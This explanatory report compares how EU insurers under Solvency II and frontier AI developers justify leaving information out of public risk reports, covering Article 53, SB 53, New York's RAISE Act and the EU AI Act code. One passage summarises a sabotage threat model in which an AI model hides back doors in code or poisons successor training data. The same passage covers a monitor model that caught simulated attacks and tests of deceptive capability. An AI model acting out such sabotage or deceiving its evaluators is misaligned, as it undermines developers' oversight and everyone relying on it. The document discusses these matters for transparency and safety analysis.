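# Reasons for withholding information from public risk reports in insurance and frontier AI

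## What are these risk reports, and what does it mean to withhold something from one?

In a public risk report, a company describes the dangers connected with its own business. Insurers in the European Union (EU) must publish one every year. Some frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, have begun to publish similar reports. An insurer writes mainly about what could go wrong for the insurer, and therefore for the people who rely on it to pay, while an AI developer writes about the harm its models could do to others, including people who have never used them.

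Insurers and frontier AI developers both leave information out of their public risk reports and give reasons for doing so. An insurer may argue that a figure would help a competitor, and an AI developer that a test result would help a terrorist. To judge these reasons, readers need to know what the reports contain and how companies can leave information out.

### What insurers report

An insurer collects a small, certain payment, called a premium, from many people and promises a large payment to the few who suffer a loss. Suppose it covers 1,000 houses against fire, each with a one in 500 chance of burning down in a given year and each costing €250,000 to rebuild. It should expect two fires a year and €500,000 in claims. A premium of €600 per house brings in €600,000, which is enough in an ordinary year. If four houses burn down, claims come to €1 million, and the insurer has to pay the missing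 €400,000 from its own capital.

An insurer is solvent when its assets cover what it owes. Solvency matters more to policyholders than to the customers of most businesses, because policyholders pay first and find out later, perhaps decades later with a life policy, whether the company can keep its promise. If it fails, those who have grown old or ill since buying their policies may find no other company willing to offer the same cover. Few policyholders could judge from the outside whether an insurer has enough capital, so public authorities called supervisors authorise and oversee insurers. In the EU, they do this under Solvency II (Directive 2009/138/EC), which the European Parliament describes as the main EU legislation on insurance.

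Under Solvency II, each insurer must publish a Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) once a year. Article 51 of the directive, available in *Report on solvency and financial condition* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, requires the report to cover five subjects: the business and its performance, the system of governance, the exposure to each category of risk, the methods for valuing assets and liabilities, and the management of capital. In the capital section, the insurer states how much capital it has and how much it needs on two measures. The Solvency Capital Requirement corresponds to a loss expected only once in 200 years, and the Minimum Capital Requirement is a lower floor. Chaplin, Charalambous and Machado, in *The Standard Formula*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, give market discipline as one purpose of the report. Customers and investors who see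 a weak balance sheet can take their money elsewhere, which gives managers a motive to keep it strong. The insurer must publish the report within 14 weeks of the end of its financial year and keep it on its website for five years. *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends Solvency II, and from 30 January 2027, as Lowet explains, insurers will have to divide the SFCR into a short part for policyholders and a fuller one for market professionals.

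The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) has a much smaller readership. The insurer uses it to study its own risks and work out how much capital it needs, given its strategy and risk tolerance. EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* covers Article 45, which also requires the insurer to examine how far its real risks depart from the assumptions behind its official capital requirement. The insurer repeats the assessment regularly, and without delay after any significant change in its risks, and reports the results to its supervisor. Because the ORSA must inform strategic decisions, it can include material that rarely suits a public document, such as how a planned expansion into a new market would affect the company's capital.

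### What AI developers report

An AI risk report is a developer's published assessment of the severe risks of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from the company that makes the Claude models, provides for one every three to six months. Developers also publish system cards, which accompany the release of a single model and focus on what it can do. Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models that only its staff use. Other developers' reports may differ.

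The section on sabotage in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* shows what goes into such an assessment. It starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would come about. In this case, an AI model working inside a company or a government abuses its access, for instance by hiding a back door in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. The section then covers tests of whether the model could do this and whether it is inclined to. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had no consistent dangerous goals and could not deceive well enough to invalidate the tests. The section also describes safeguards, including a second model that reviewed at least a tenth of the code edits and commands Claude produced for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. In an early trial, this second model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic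 concluded from all this that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means that models act against their makers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another disclosure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

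Unlike an insurer, Anthropic wrote this without a supervisor overseeing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with revealing a good deal that it had no duty to reveal. He called the report a moderately positive update, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Readers with only the public version cannot check that presumption.

### Four ways to keep information out of view

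Some information stays private because nobody has to publish it. An insurer must describe in its SFCR how it carries out the ORSA and how often it reviews it, as Chaplin and colleagues note, but it does not have to include the results. Nor does it have to explain to the public why it left them out, and the SFCR does not indicate that they are missing.

A redaction removes a passage from the public version of a document that exists in full elsewhere, and it leaves a visible gap. In Anthropic's February report, even the title of Appendix 7.7 is missing. The heading is "Appendix redacted", and the reason in the footnote is "public safety considerations". Anthropic promises in its policy to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and outsiders sometimes get a fuller version than the public one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*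 (2026) draws on a private version of the August report that Anthropic shared with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A summary is harder to spot because the company publishes its conclusion but withholds the evidence, and the text still reads as if it were complete. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had no specific redactions to comment on, but METR found that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

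An insurer can withhold some information temporarily by delaying its disclosure. If its capital falls below the Minimum Capital Requirement, it has three months to fix the shortfall before it must tell the public. It has six months for a significant shortfall against the higher Solvency Capital Requirement. An insurer that doesn't give its supervisor a realistic recovery plan must disclose the shortfall immediately. Even if the insurer fixes the shortfall in time, Article 51 requires that year's SFCR to state its amount, origin and consequences.

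A ground is a stated reason for withholding information that a company would otherwise publish. A company needs a ground to redact an appendix, but an insurer needs none to keep its ORSA results private, because lawmakers never asked for their publication. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details bearing on safety and security are legitimately confidential. Under their proposal for independent audits, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive everything, while outsiders could be given a summarised or redacted version. They also warn that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld unfavourable findings. A company's stated grounds therefore need testing, like its other claims.

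### Who would bear the harm

Reasons for withholding information can be usefully grouped by who would be harmed if it came out. Often it is the company itself. An insurer that revealed how it prices an unusual risk, or a developer that revealed how it trains its models, would let competitors benefit from work it had paid for. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect this kind of proprietary information.

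A company may also withhold information because it has promised a contract partner that it would. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, may not want the rest of the market to know its terms, and an organisation that works with an AI developer may have made confidentiality a condition. How much weight the promise deserves depends partly on why the company made it, since two firms could agree to keep something secret just because both would prefer the public not to know.

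Disclosure can also hurt the company's own customers. In finance, bad news could start a run, in which people rush to withdraw their money partly because others are doing so. Policyholders who stay might then end up worse off than if nobody had heard the news. A report could also violate an individual customer's privacy.

Other reasons for withholding information are about protecting people who aren't the developer's customers and may never have heard of it. For example, published details of a model's weak points could help someone build a weapon that harms them. Anthropic cited this kind of harm to explain its missing appendix.

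Disclosure could do its widest harm by speeding up the race between AI developers, which would affect everyone. In November 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is that rivals who learn what works will build more powerful models sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare for them.

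The same passage can fall into more than one of these classes. A training method is a commercial asset that would also let rivals move faster, so a developer might withhold it to protect its income or to protect the public, and readers could not tell which from the redaction alone. Stated reasons only partly solve this problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gave misuse risk and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for redaction, and these two deserve quite different treatment. Both leave outsiders with less information, but commercial redactions benefit the company, while misuse redactions protect the outsiders themselves. Preventing misuse is the better reason if it is true, so a company whose real concern is commercial has a motive to claim it. Export controls, which Anthropic's policy also mentions, are a reason that doesn't identify a victim, so readers have to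 work out what harm the lawmakers had in mind.

Another reason for secrecy is that people may assess their own company more frankly when they know the public will never read the result. This reason applies whatever a particular passage contains.

### Five questions for any ground

What harm would disclosure cause, how, and to whom? Who decides whether the information stays private? When does the reason for withholding it stop applying?

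A claim that disclosure would cause harm is weak without an explanation of how. For example, "competitors would benefit" is incomplete without saying what a competitor could do with the figure that it cannot do already, and whether it could get the figure elsewhere. How much secrecy the public should accept also depends on who would be harmed. The decision to withhold may rest with an insurance supervisor, as it does under Article 53 of Solvency II, or with the AI developer, within the limits of its own policy and laws such as California's SB 53.

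Reasons for withholding information can expire, but this is easy to overlook, and the information tends to stay withheld through inertia. An attacker may have no use for a weakness that the developer has since repaired, and a method is no longer worth guarding once every rival has discovered it. Lawmakers can set an end date in advance. For example, Article 51 allowed member states to exempt insurers from separately publishing the amount of any capital add-on (extra capital that a supervisor orders an insurer to hold), but only for a transitional period ending no later than 31 December 2020.

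These questions have very different answers for two of the cases above. Publishing an insurer's capital shortfall immediately would presumably reduce confidence in the insurer and make a rescue harder, which would hurt policyholders. Lawmakers decided in advance that the insurer may stay silent for three or six months, or less if there is no credible plan. For Anthropic's redacted appendix, the public knows that Anthropic made the decision and that the harm concerns public safety, which suggests that the victims would be strangers. It doesn't know how publication would lead to that harm. This may be unavoidable, since explaining it might reveal part of the appendix. But the footnote also doesn't give a date or event after which Anthropic would restore the text, even though a date would reveal nothing about the contents.

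## What may a European insurer leave out of its public report?

An insurer in the EU needs its supervisor's permission to withhold information that belongs in its solvency and financial condition report (SFCR). Article 53 of Solvency II allows this only if publishing the information would give competitors a "significant undue advantage", or if the insurer owes a duty of confidentiality to its policyholders or to others it does business with. The insurer cannot withhold its capital figures on either ground.

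An insurer doesn't need permission to leave out immaterial information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), which sets out the report's contents, information is material if leaving it out could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the report.

### The two grounds

Article 53, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook, doesn't define "significant" or "undue". "Significant" presumably excludes minor advantages. "Undue" is harder to interpret, because almost any frank report helps competitors a little. If an insurer reports heavy losses on car insurance, its rivals can guess that its prices will rise. But customers learn the same thing, and the report exists partly so that they can act on that information. The advantage looks more clearly undue when rivals learn something the insurer paid to develop, such as a pricing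 method, and the public learns little from it.

To withhold information on the secrecy ground, an insurer has to show that it has an obligation to a policyholder or another counterparty, such as a reinsurer, and that the obligation covers the information. It doesn't have to show that disclosure would harm anyone.

Under paragraph 1, supervisors "shall permit" non-disclosure where either ground applies. A supervisor can refuse if the insurer hasn't shown that one does, but nothing in the paragraph allows a refusal because the public would benefit from the information. EIOPA has called the exemption a "right to non-disclose". In Ireland, Regulation 55 requires the insurer to apply in writing with relevant documents, and the Central Bank grants the waiver only if satisfied that one of the grounds applies.

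Paragraph 2 requires the insurer to state in its SFCR that it has permission to withhold something, and to give the reasons. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which they can't with the unpublished results of an ORSA. They may not learn much more than they do from Anthropic's footnote about public safety, but they know that a public authority has accepted the reasons. Article 304 of the delegated regulation, as revised by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), also requires the insurer to give the supervisor the withheld material in its regular supervisory report, a confidential counterpart to the SFCR.

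Paragraph 3 lets an insurer refer to information it has already published under another law instead of repeating it, provided that the information is equivalent in nature and scope. The information remains public, although a vague reference could make it hard to find. Chaplin and colleagues note that EIOPA's guidelines require the reference to lead directly to the information and not to a general document.

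### Why the capital figures stay public

Under paragraph 4, the exemption does not cover the capital section of the report, set out in Article 51(1)(e). For that section, the European Commission's regulation requires insurers to sort their own funds (the capital they can use to absorb losses) by quality, split the Solvency Capital Requirement by type of risk, and explain any material change in that requirement. If they fell below the Minimum Capital Requirement, they must give the period and largest amount of the shortfall.

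Without paragraph 4, the competition ground would be most useful to the weakest insurers. Suppose an insurer needs €100 million of capital and has €90 million. It could truthfully argue that rivals would show this figure to the insurer's customers and win many of them over. But those customers have the strongest reason to know about the shortfall. Paragraph 4 rules out the insurer's argument in advance, so the supervisor doesn't have to weigh the insurer's interests against its customers' while the insurer is in trouble.

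The secrecy ground doesn't apply to these figures either, with one small exception in the regulation. Some insurers count capital that they can call on but have not yet received, such as a guarantee. They must report the amount, but they leave out the guarantor's name if giving it is legally impossible or impracticable, or if the guarantor is not material.

Paragraph 4 currently protects disclosure of the capital figures better than disclosure of the reasoning behind them. An insurer's capital is roughly its assets minus its liabilities, many of which it has to estimate. With €1.1 billion of assets and €1 billion of estimated liabilities, it has €100 million of capital. If the liabilities turn out to be 5% higher, it has only €50 million. The methods and main assumptions behind the estimate go in the valuation section, where an insurer can ask to withhold information, so readers could have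 an exact capital figure without the information they need to judge it.

### How long permission lasts

An insurer's permission to withhold information lasts only as long as the reason for it, under Article 299 of the delegated regulation, which appears in EIOPA's *Solvency and financial condition report*. The insurer must notify its supervisor as soon as the reason no longer applies.

Article 299 sets no end date for permission and no timetable for reviews, so in practice much depends on the insurer. The insurer is usually the first to know that a secret has lost its value, and it has little to gain from saying so. But permission lapses even if the insurer stays silent, so one that still withholds the price of a product it stopped selling years ago may be doing so without permission.

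Secrecy obligations can last much longer than commercial secrets. A confidentiality clause with no end date could allow an insurer to withhold information indefinitely, even after the information is no longer useful to anyone.

### Can an insurer create its own ground?

The secrecy ground also has a loophole, because an insurer could agree to confidentiality just so it can tell its supervisor that a contract prevents publication.

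EIOPA tried to close this loophole in 2015 by telling insurers, in Guideline 32, not to enter into contracts that bind them to secrecy about information the SFCR must contain. In February 2018, someone asked EIOPA to delete the guideline, arguing that it contradicts the directive, which allows insurers to withhold information because of secrecy obligations. The questioner also argued that data protection laws always protect a contract between two business partners, unless the contract breaks criminal law.

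The data protection argument is weak, because EU data protection law covers information about individuals, not the commercial terms that two companies agree. The contradiction was worth raising, and EIOPA responded to it in Q and A 1481. It said that the guideline was aimed at insurers that put secrecy clauses into contracts in advance to avoid disclosure. It added that any non-disclosure needs the national supervisor's permission, and that the guideline doesn't interfere with an insurer's right to ask for that permission.

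This answer removes the contradiction by narrowing the guideline. Read literally, Guideline 32 covers any promise to keep required information secret, including one that a reinsurer insisted on for its own reasons. On EIOPA's reading, whether the guideline covers a promise depends on why the insurer agreed to it. That is fairer to insurers with little bargaining power but harder for the supervisor to apply, because contracts rarely record why a clause is there, and a clause that both sides wanted may have had several purposes.

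EIOPA's revised guidelines, which apply from 30 January 2027, omit Guideline 32. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on reporting* (2025) proposed deleting it on the grounds that Article 53(1) and Article 299 were already sufficiently clear. The *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) confirms the deletion, which is part of a simplification that reduces the number of guidelines from 39 to 22. EIOPA says the changes are meant to clarify and streamline the guidelines, not to lower what supervisors expect.

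EIOPA's reason for the deletion is not convincing on this point. Article 53(1) refers to obligations that bind the insurer, and Article 299 to how long permission lasts. Neither mentions an insurer that takes on an obligation to avoid disclosure. A supervisor could still reject such an obligation as a reason for withholding information, and cite EIOPA's assurance that expectations have not changed. But the insurer could reply that Article 53 requires supervisors to permit non-disclosure wherever a binding obligation exists, and the supervisor would no longer have a guideline to cite.

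### An example with one reinsurance contract

An insurer that covers fish farms against storms and disease might collect €10 million a year in premiums and have a single reinsurance contract. It pays the reinsurer €3 million a year, and the reinsurer covers the part of any loss between €2 million and €20 million. Even if the insurer reported only combined figures for its reinsurance, it would reveal the terms of this contract, because it has no others to combine them with. If it had 40 such contracts, outsiders would struggle to work out the terms of any one of them from the combined figures.

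A competitor that has never insured a fish farm could use these figures to help price its own policies. The reinsurer charges €3 million to cover up to €18 million of a single loss. Leaving aside the reinsurer's costs and profit, that would be a fair price if a loss used up the whole cover about once every six years. Large, rare losses are the hardest part of this business to price, and the competitor would get a specialist's estimate of them for free. It could use that estimate to work out how far it could undercut the insurer.

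The insurer first has to work out where in the report the terms would appear. Its results for fish-farm insurance go under business and performance, the description of its reinsurance under risk profile, and the money it expects to recover from the reinsurer under valuation. Under the rules in force until January 2027, it can ask to withhold information from all three sections. It can't ask to withhold its capital requirement, even though that figure partly reflects how much risk the reinsurance removes.

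Next, the insurer applies for permission. The United Kingdom kept these grounds after leaving the EU, and its form shows what an application can involve. In *Supplementary information for applications for non-disclosure of information*, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British insurance supervisor, asks which ground the insurer relies on, which items it wants to leave out and why the ground applies. An insurer that relies on secrecy must describe the obligation and how publication would breach it, with evidence if necessary and available. For the fish-farm insurer, the calculation above would be a good start on the competition ground. The supervisor might object that any serious competitor could ask the same reinsurer for a quote. If so, publication would only save the competitor the effort of asking, which is hardly a significant advantage.

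If the contract contains a confidentiality clause, the insurer could rely on the secrecy ground as well. The supervisor would then want to know where the clause came from. A clause that the reinsurer puts in all its contracts is unlikely to be an attempt to avoid disclosure, but one that the insurer's own lawyers requested a month before the SFCR was due would look more like it.

If the supervisor agrees that the price and limits of the reinsurance contract can stay private, the insurer should still disclose that it depends on one reinsurer, because this matters to policyholders and reveals little to competitors. If the reinsurer failed, the insurer would have to bear a €20 million loss alone, twice its annual premium income. The Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) would state that the insurer has left out the price and limits because publishing them would give competitors a significant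 undue advantage. The supervisor would receive the full terms.

Two years later, the insurer replaces the contract with cover from five reinsurers. It can now publish combined figures without revealing what any of them charges. Because the reason for secrecy no longer applies, the permission ends and the insurer must notify its supervisor.

### What changes in January 2027

From 30 January 2027, insurers will be able to withhold less of what they have to report. Directive (EU) 2025/2, which revises Solvency II, keeps the two grounds for withholding information but rewrites paragraph 4 of Article 53. Insurers will not be able to use those grounds to withhold information on their risk profile or capital management, in either the part for policyholders or the part for market professionals. They also won't be able to withhold the statement on whether they have a material exposure to climate change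 risks. Chaplin and colleagues expected in 2024 that the existing rules on non-disclosure would remain in effect. The grounds will remain, but they will apply to less of the report.

How much less an insurer can withhold depends on what counts as risk profile. The European Commission settled this in its amending regulation, which it published in February 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The Commission puts material risk concentrations and risk-reduction techniques under capital management and risk profile, so insurers will have to disclose them. It keeps money due from reinsurers under valuation, so an insurer can still ask to withhold that information.

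The fish-farm insurer would therefore have to describe its reinsurance. If its dependence on one reinsurer is a material concentration of risk, it would have to disclose that too. It could probably keep the price private, since a description of a technique need not include its cost. Insurers must currently also explain how they monitor whether their risk-reduction techniques continue to work, but the new article on risk profile only requires them to describe the techniques.

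The directive also lets some insurers publish less without needing a ground for it. Captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover its own group's risks, benefit most. If they meet certain conditions, such as selling no compulsory liability insurance, they only have to publish a set of standard figures. Insurers that count as small and non-complex can limit the part of the report for professionals to such figures, as long as they publish a full report every three years. Reinsurers may omit the part for policyholders.

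Most of these exemptions have little to do with secrecy. A captive has few outside policyholders to inform, and a small insurer may find a long report expensive to write. But the exemptions can still keep information from readers, much as secrecy would. Someone who wants to know how a small insurer values its liabilities may have to wait up to three years, and Article 53 doesn't require the insurer to explain the omission, because the insurer hasn't used that article's exemption.

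Other changes should make the published figures more reliable. Under a new Article 51a, an auditor must check the balance sheet in the SFCR, unless the insurer is a captive or is small and non-complex. Insurers will have 18 weeks from the end of their financial year to publish, four more than now, partly to allow time for the audit.

### The United Kingdom's version

British insurers follow a separate rulebook, and the 2025 directive doesn't apply to them. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Permitted Non-Disclosure*, as it stood in June 2025, the authority can grant a waiver on the same two grounds as in the EU. The insurer must state in its report which ground applies and notify the authority when the reason ends. The waiver doesn't cover the capital section. The time limit is now an expectation in the authority's policy statement *Solvency II regulatory reporting waivers* (2024)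 that a waiver should last only as long as the reason for it.

The gap between the two systems will widen in January 2027, when EU insurers lose the option of asking to withhold parts of their risk profile. British insurers will keep that option unless the Prudential Regulation Authority changes its rules.

Two other British changes may matter more in practice. Chaplin and colleagues report that, under rules due to take effect at the end of 2024, information is material if omitting it could influence the authority's judgement. The test used to be whether the omission could influence the judgement of the report's readers. An insurer might therefore not need a waiver to leave out something that would interest a policyholder but not the authority. The authority also stopped requiring the regular supervisory report at the end of 2023. In the EU, insurers use that report to give the supervisor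 the information they withhold from the public, so the British authority has to get it another way, such as through the waiver application.

### How often do insurers use the exemption?

We found no count of how often insurers request or receive permission to withhold information under Article 53. The yearly statistics that supervisors must send to EIOPA under Article 52 cover capital add-ons. The 2025 directive adds the number of insurers using lighter rules for smaller or simpler companies, but not the number with permission to withhold information.

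A reader could roughly count the permissions supervisors have granted by going through insurers' SFCRs, because every insurer that uses the exemption has to state this in its report, and the reports stay online for five years. The count wouldn't include refused requests, so a low number could mean that supervisors are strict or that insurers rarely ask.

Insurers may have little reason to ask permission to withhold information if they can write vaguely instead. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) reports one comment from the consultation that insurers had put a lot of generic information into the sections on business, governance and risk profile. EIOPA itself observed that reports often repeated legal requirements, and proposed that insurers avoid padding and give information specific to their company. This doesn't prove that insurers were hiding anything,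 since generic text is also easy to write. But a paragraph that could describe any insurer reveals very little about the one that published it, and the insurer can publish it without permission or an explanatory statement.

### Reasons that Article 53 does not allow

Neither of the two grounds in Article 53 lets an insurer withhold information because it might alarm the public, even if there is a real danger of a run. The closest provision in Solvency II, which is in a different article, allows a delay before an insurer has to announce a capital shortfall.

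Public safety is not a ground for withholding information under Article 53 either. Suppose an insurer sells kidnap insurance, mostly to companies in one small country. If its report showed this, criminals could infer that local companies had the means to pay a ransom. The insurer could ask to withhold the information if it had promised its policyholders secrecy, or if competitors would gain a significant undue advantage from it. The risk of more kidnappings would not be enough by itself. Anthropic gave public safety as its only reason for redacting an appendix, and an insurer could not get permission on that basis.

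## What may an AI developer leave out of its public report?

An AI developer usually decides for itself what to leave out of its public risk report, whereas an insurer needs its supervisor's permission under Article 53 of Solvency II. Neither the American state laws on frontier AI nor the EU's code of practice requires a developer to get permission before it cuts a passage. They do limit its reasons for doing so, and the state laws also require it to explain the omission. Where no law requires a report, the main limits are in the company's own policy.

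### California's list of grounds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model that needed less computing falls outside the law, even if it is very capable. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

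Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

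The law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out a great deal without redacting anything. For example, it could summarize 90 pages of test results in two paragraphs, and the law's redaction clause wouldn't apply because the developer never had to publish the 90 pages.

A developer may redact a document that it publishes under the law only when the cut is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A passage that would merely embarrass the company doesn't qualify. A passage that would help a rival a little doesn't qualify either, unless it contains a trade secret. The law doesn't define "trade secret".

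Insurers can withhold information because they promised a business partner to keep it confidential, but such a promise is not on the list for AI developers. The clause also protects only the developer's own trade secrets. If a document required by the law contained a testing firm's methods, which the developer had promised not to reveal, the developer would have to argue that a federal or state law, such as trade secret law, forbade it to publish them. A duty under European law would not be enough to justify withholding them.

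The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. This exception makes sense, because if a developer removed the description of an unrepaired hole in its network, a note reading "unrepaired security hole" would encourage attackers to look for it. But the exception also lets the developer judge how much it can safely explain about its own redactions, and a cautious lawyer will probably advise it to explain very little.

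SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require it to give that text to any authority. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer under the law, and the unredacted text would presumably matter in such a case. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban may matter more than the clause on redactions. It isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it appears to cover voluntary reports too. If a developer ran ten tests, published the nine that its model passed and left out the tenth without saying so, it could break the law even in a report that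 it had no duty to write.

### Risks that go to the state in confidence

A model can be dangerous before its release, while only the developer's staff are using it. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

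The California Legislature justified this secrecy by saying that publishing such documents could endanger people or hinder the response to an incident. Because that judgement covers the whole class of documents, a developer doesn't have to justify withholding any particular passage. From 2027 the office will report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The law doesn't require that report to cover the internal-use summaries.

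These summaries resemble an insurer's ORSA, which also goes to an authority and not to the public. But an insurance supervisor can order an insurer to hold more capital after reading its ORSA, while SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over a model. The state may learn that a developer considers its internal use risky and be able to do little about it under this law.

A developer is free to publish the same information. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports cover some of its internal models, and they disclose more about those models to the public than SB 53 would have required.

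### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the grounds for redaction, the duty to describe and justify each one, and the five-year storage requirement.

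According to JD Supra's summary, the original act let developers redact information to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers, and to prevent the release of confidential information or information controlled by state or federal law. The amendment removed "confidential information", which could have covered almost anything a company marks as confidential. It also removed privacy, although developers can still redact personal details if a privacy law requires it. It added cybersecurity and national security.

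New York gives its officials a somewhat stronger position than California does. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risk, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. The developer must also send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. These are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. It can also consider new publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency, so a future rule could make public some of what is now private.

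The amended text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California put the public reports and the confidential summaries in one section, and New York's drafters may have missed a reference when they split it. Until a court rules on the exemption, a requester could argue that it doesn't cover the summaries, though a court would probably read it as the drafters intended.

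Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for them.

The shared clause could also become federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that would codify recent and pending state laws, including these two and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress adopted the states' approach to redactions along with the rest, developers across the country would decide for themselves what to redact.

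### The EU's full report and its public summary

In the EU, a developer writes a full report for an authority and may then publish a summary. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can meet the extra duties by following a voluntary code, as the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains.

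A company that signs the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains all test results relevant to the systemic risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes, at a high level, the techniques the developer intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. If a new architecture makes models much more capable or cheaper to run, a summary of it may also belong in the report.

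Much of this would be valuable to a competitor, and some of it to an attacker. But the developer may redact this version only where national security laws that apply to the developer require it. It may not redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late, but only if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay.

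The Model Report must include any available reports by independent evaluators, but only so far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This leaves another gap, because a developer could put a secrecy clause in every evaluator's contract from the start, much as EIOPA worried that insurers would do with their own contracts. The word "existing" presumably prevents a developer from agreeing to secrecy after it has seen a bad result. The developer would still have to report the test results, so the AI Office would lose only the evaluator's interpretation of them.

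The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Exceptions come from the EU's directive on trade secrets and cover cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. According to *Recital 167*, the purpose is trustful cooperation between authorities, and the interests at stake also include public and national security.

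Article 78 restricts the authorities, not the developer, so it gives a developer no reason to leave information out of its public summary. It does weaken the argument for hiding anything from the AI Office. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find that the act's rules on general-purpose models follow this design throughout, with more sensitive information going to smaller audiences that must keep it confidential.

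The public gets much less information. Developers have to publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a model that is at least about as safe as a reference model meeting the code's criteria. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures. Developers can remove anything that would make those measures less effective if published, and they can also remove information to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase probably covers more than "trade secrets". For example, a large customer's plan to leave is commercially sensitive but not obviously a trade secret.

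The code does not require developers to mark or explain these removals. European readers may therefore see no sign that anything is missing, whereas Californian readers of a redacted report should at least find a note. However, European officials have the full report and could compare it with the summary, while in California the full text may never leave the company.

### What companies allow themselves

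Companies' own policies cover the reports that no law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, names four grounds for redacting a risk report:

- legal compliance, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties;
- intellectual property, which includes training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information";
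- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm;
- the personal privacy of individuals.

This list is looser than California's. Its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so Anthropic could rely on a fifth without changing the policy. Legal compliance also includes contracts, which lets Anthropic withhold information because of a promise it chose to make. An insurer can do something similar, but its supervisor can ask how the promise came about. Anthropic can also withhold confidential business information without any test of how much harm publishing it would do.

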